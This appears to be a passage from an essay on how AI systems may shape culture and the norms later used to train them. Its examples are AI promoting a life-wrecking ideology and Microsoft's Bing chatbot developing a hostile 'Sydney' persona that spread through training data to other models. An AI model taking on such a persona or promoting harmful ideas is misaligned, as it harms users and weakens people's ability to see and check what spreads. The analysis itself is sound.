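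Suppose an ideology loses 10 per cent of its followers a year because it wrecks their lives, and the remaining followers recruit replacements for half of them, so it shrinks by 5 per cent a year. If AI systems promote it and bring in another 8 per cent, it grows by 3 per cent a year while doing the same damage to each follower.

AI systems may also favour ideas that are easy for them to reproduce. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile, sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered later training data, and models from other companies can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues say this did little harm. They worry more that cultural change will speed up until people have no time to learn which new ideas are dangerous.

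Competition between groups was never a strong protection against harmful practices, because it works slowly. Foot binding, for example, lasted for centuries. People also drop practices that visibly hurt them, which works much faster. But this depends on people seeing the harm and having some say in what spreads, and AI systems could weaken both.

On either account of norms, a developer who trained systems on a community's norms, or on its members' preferences, would increasingly be measuring something that earlier systems had helped to produce. Agreement between the system and the community would then be poor evidence that either was right. To tell how people's lives were going, developers would need evidence beyond approval that the systems had shaped, such as records of health, debt or injury.
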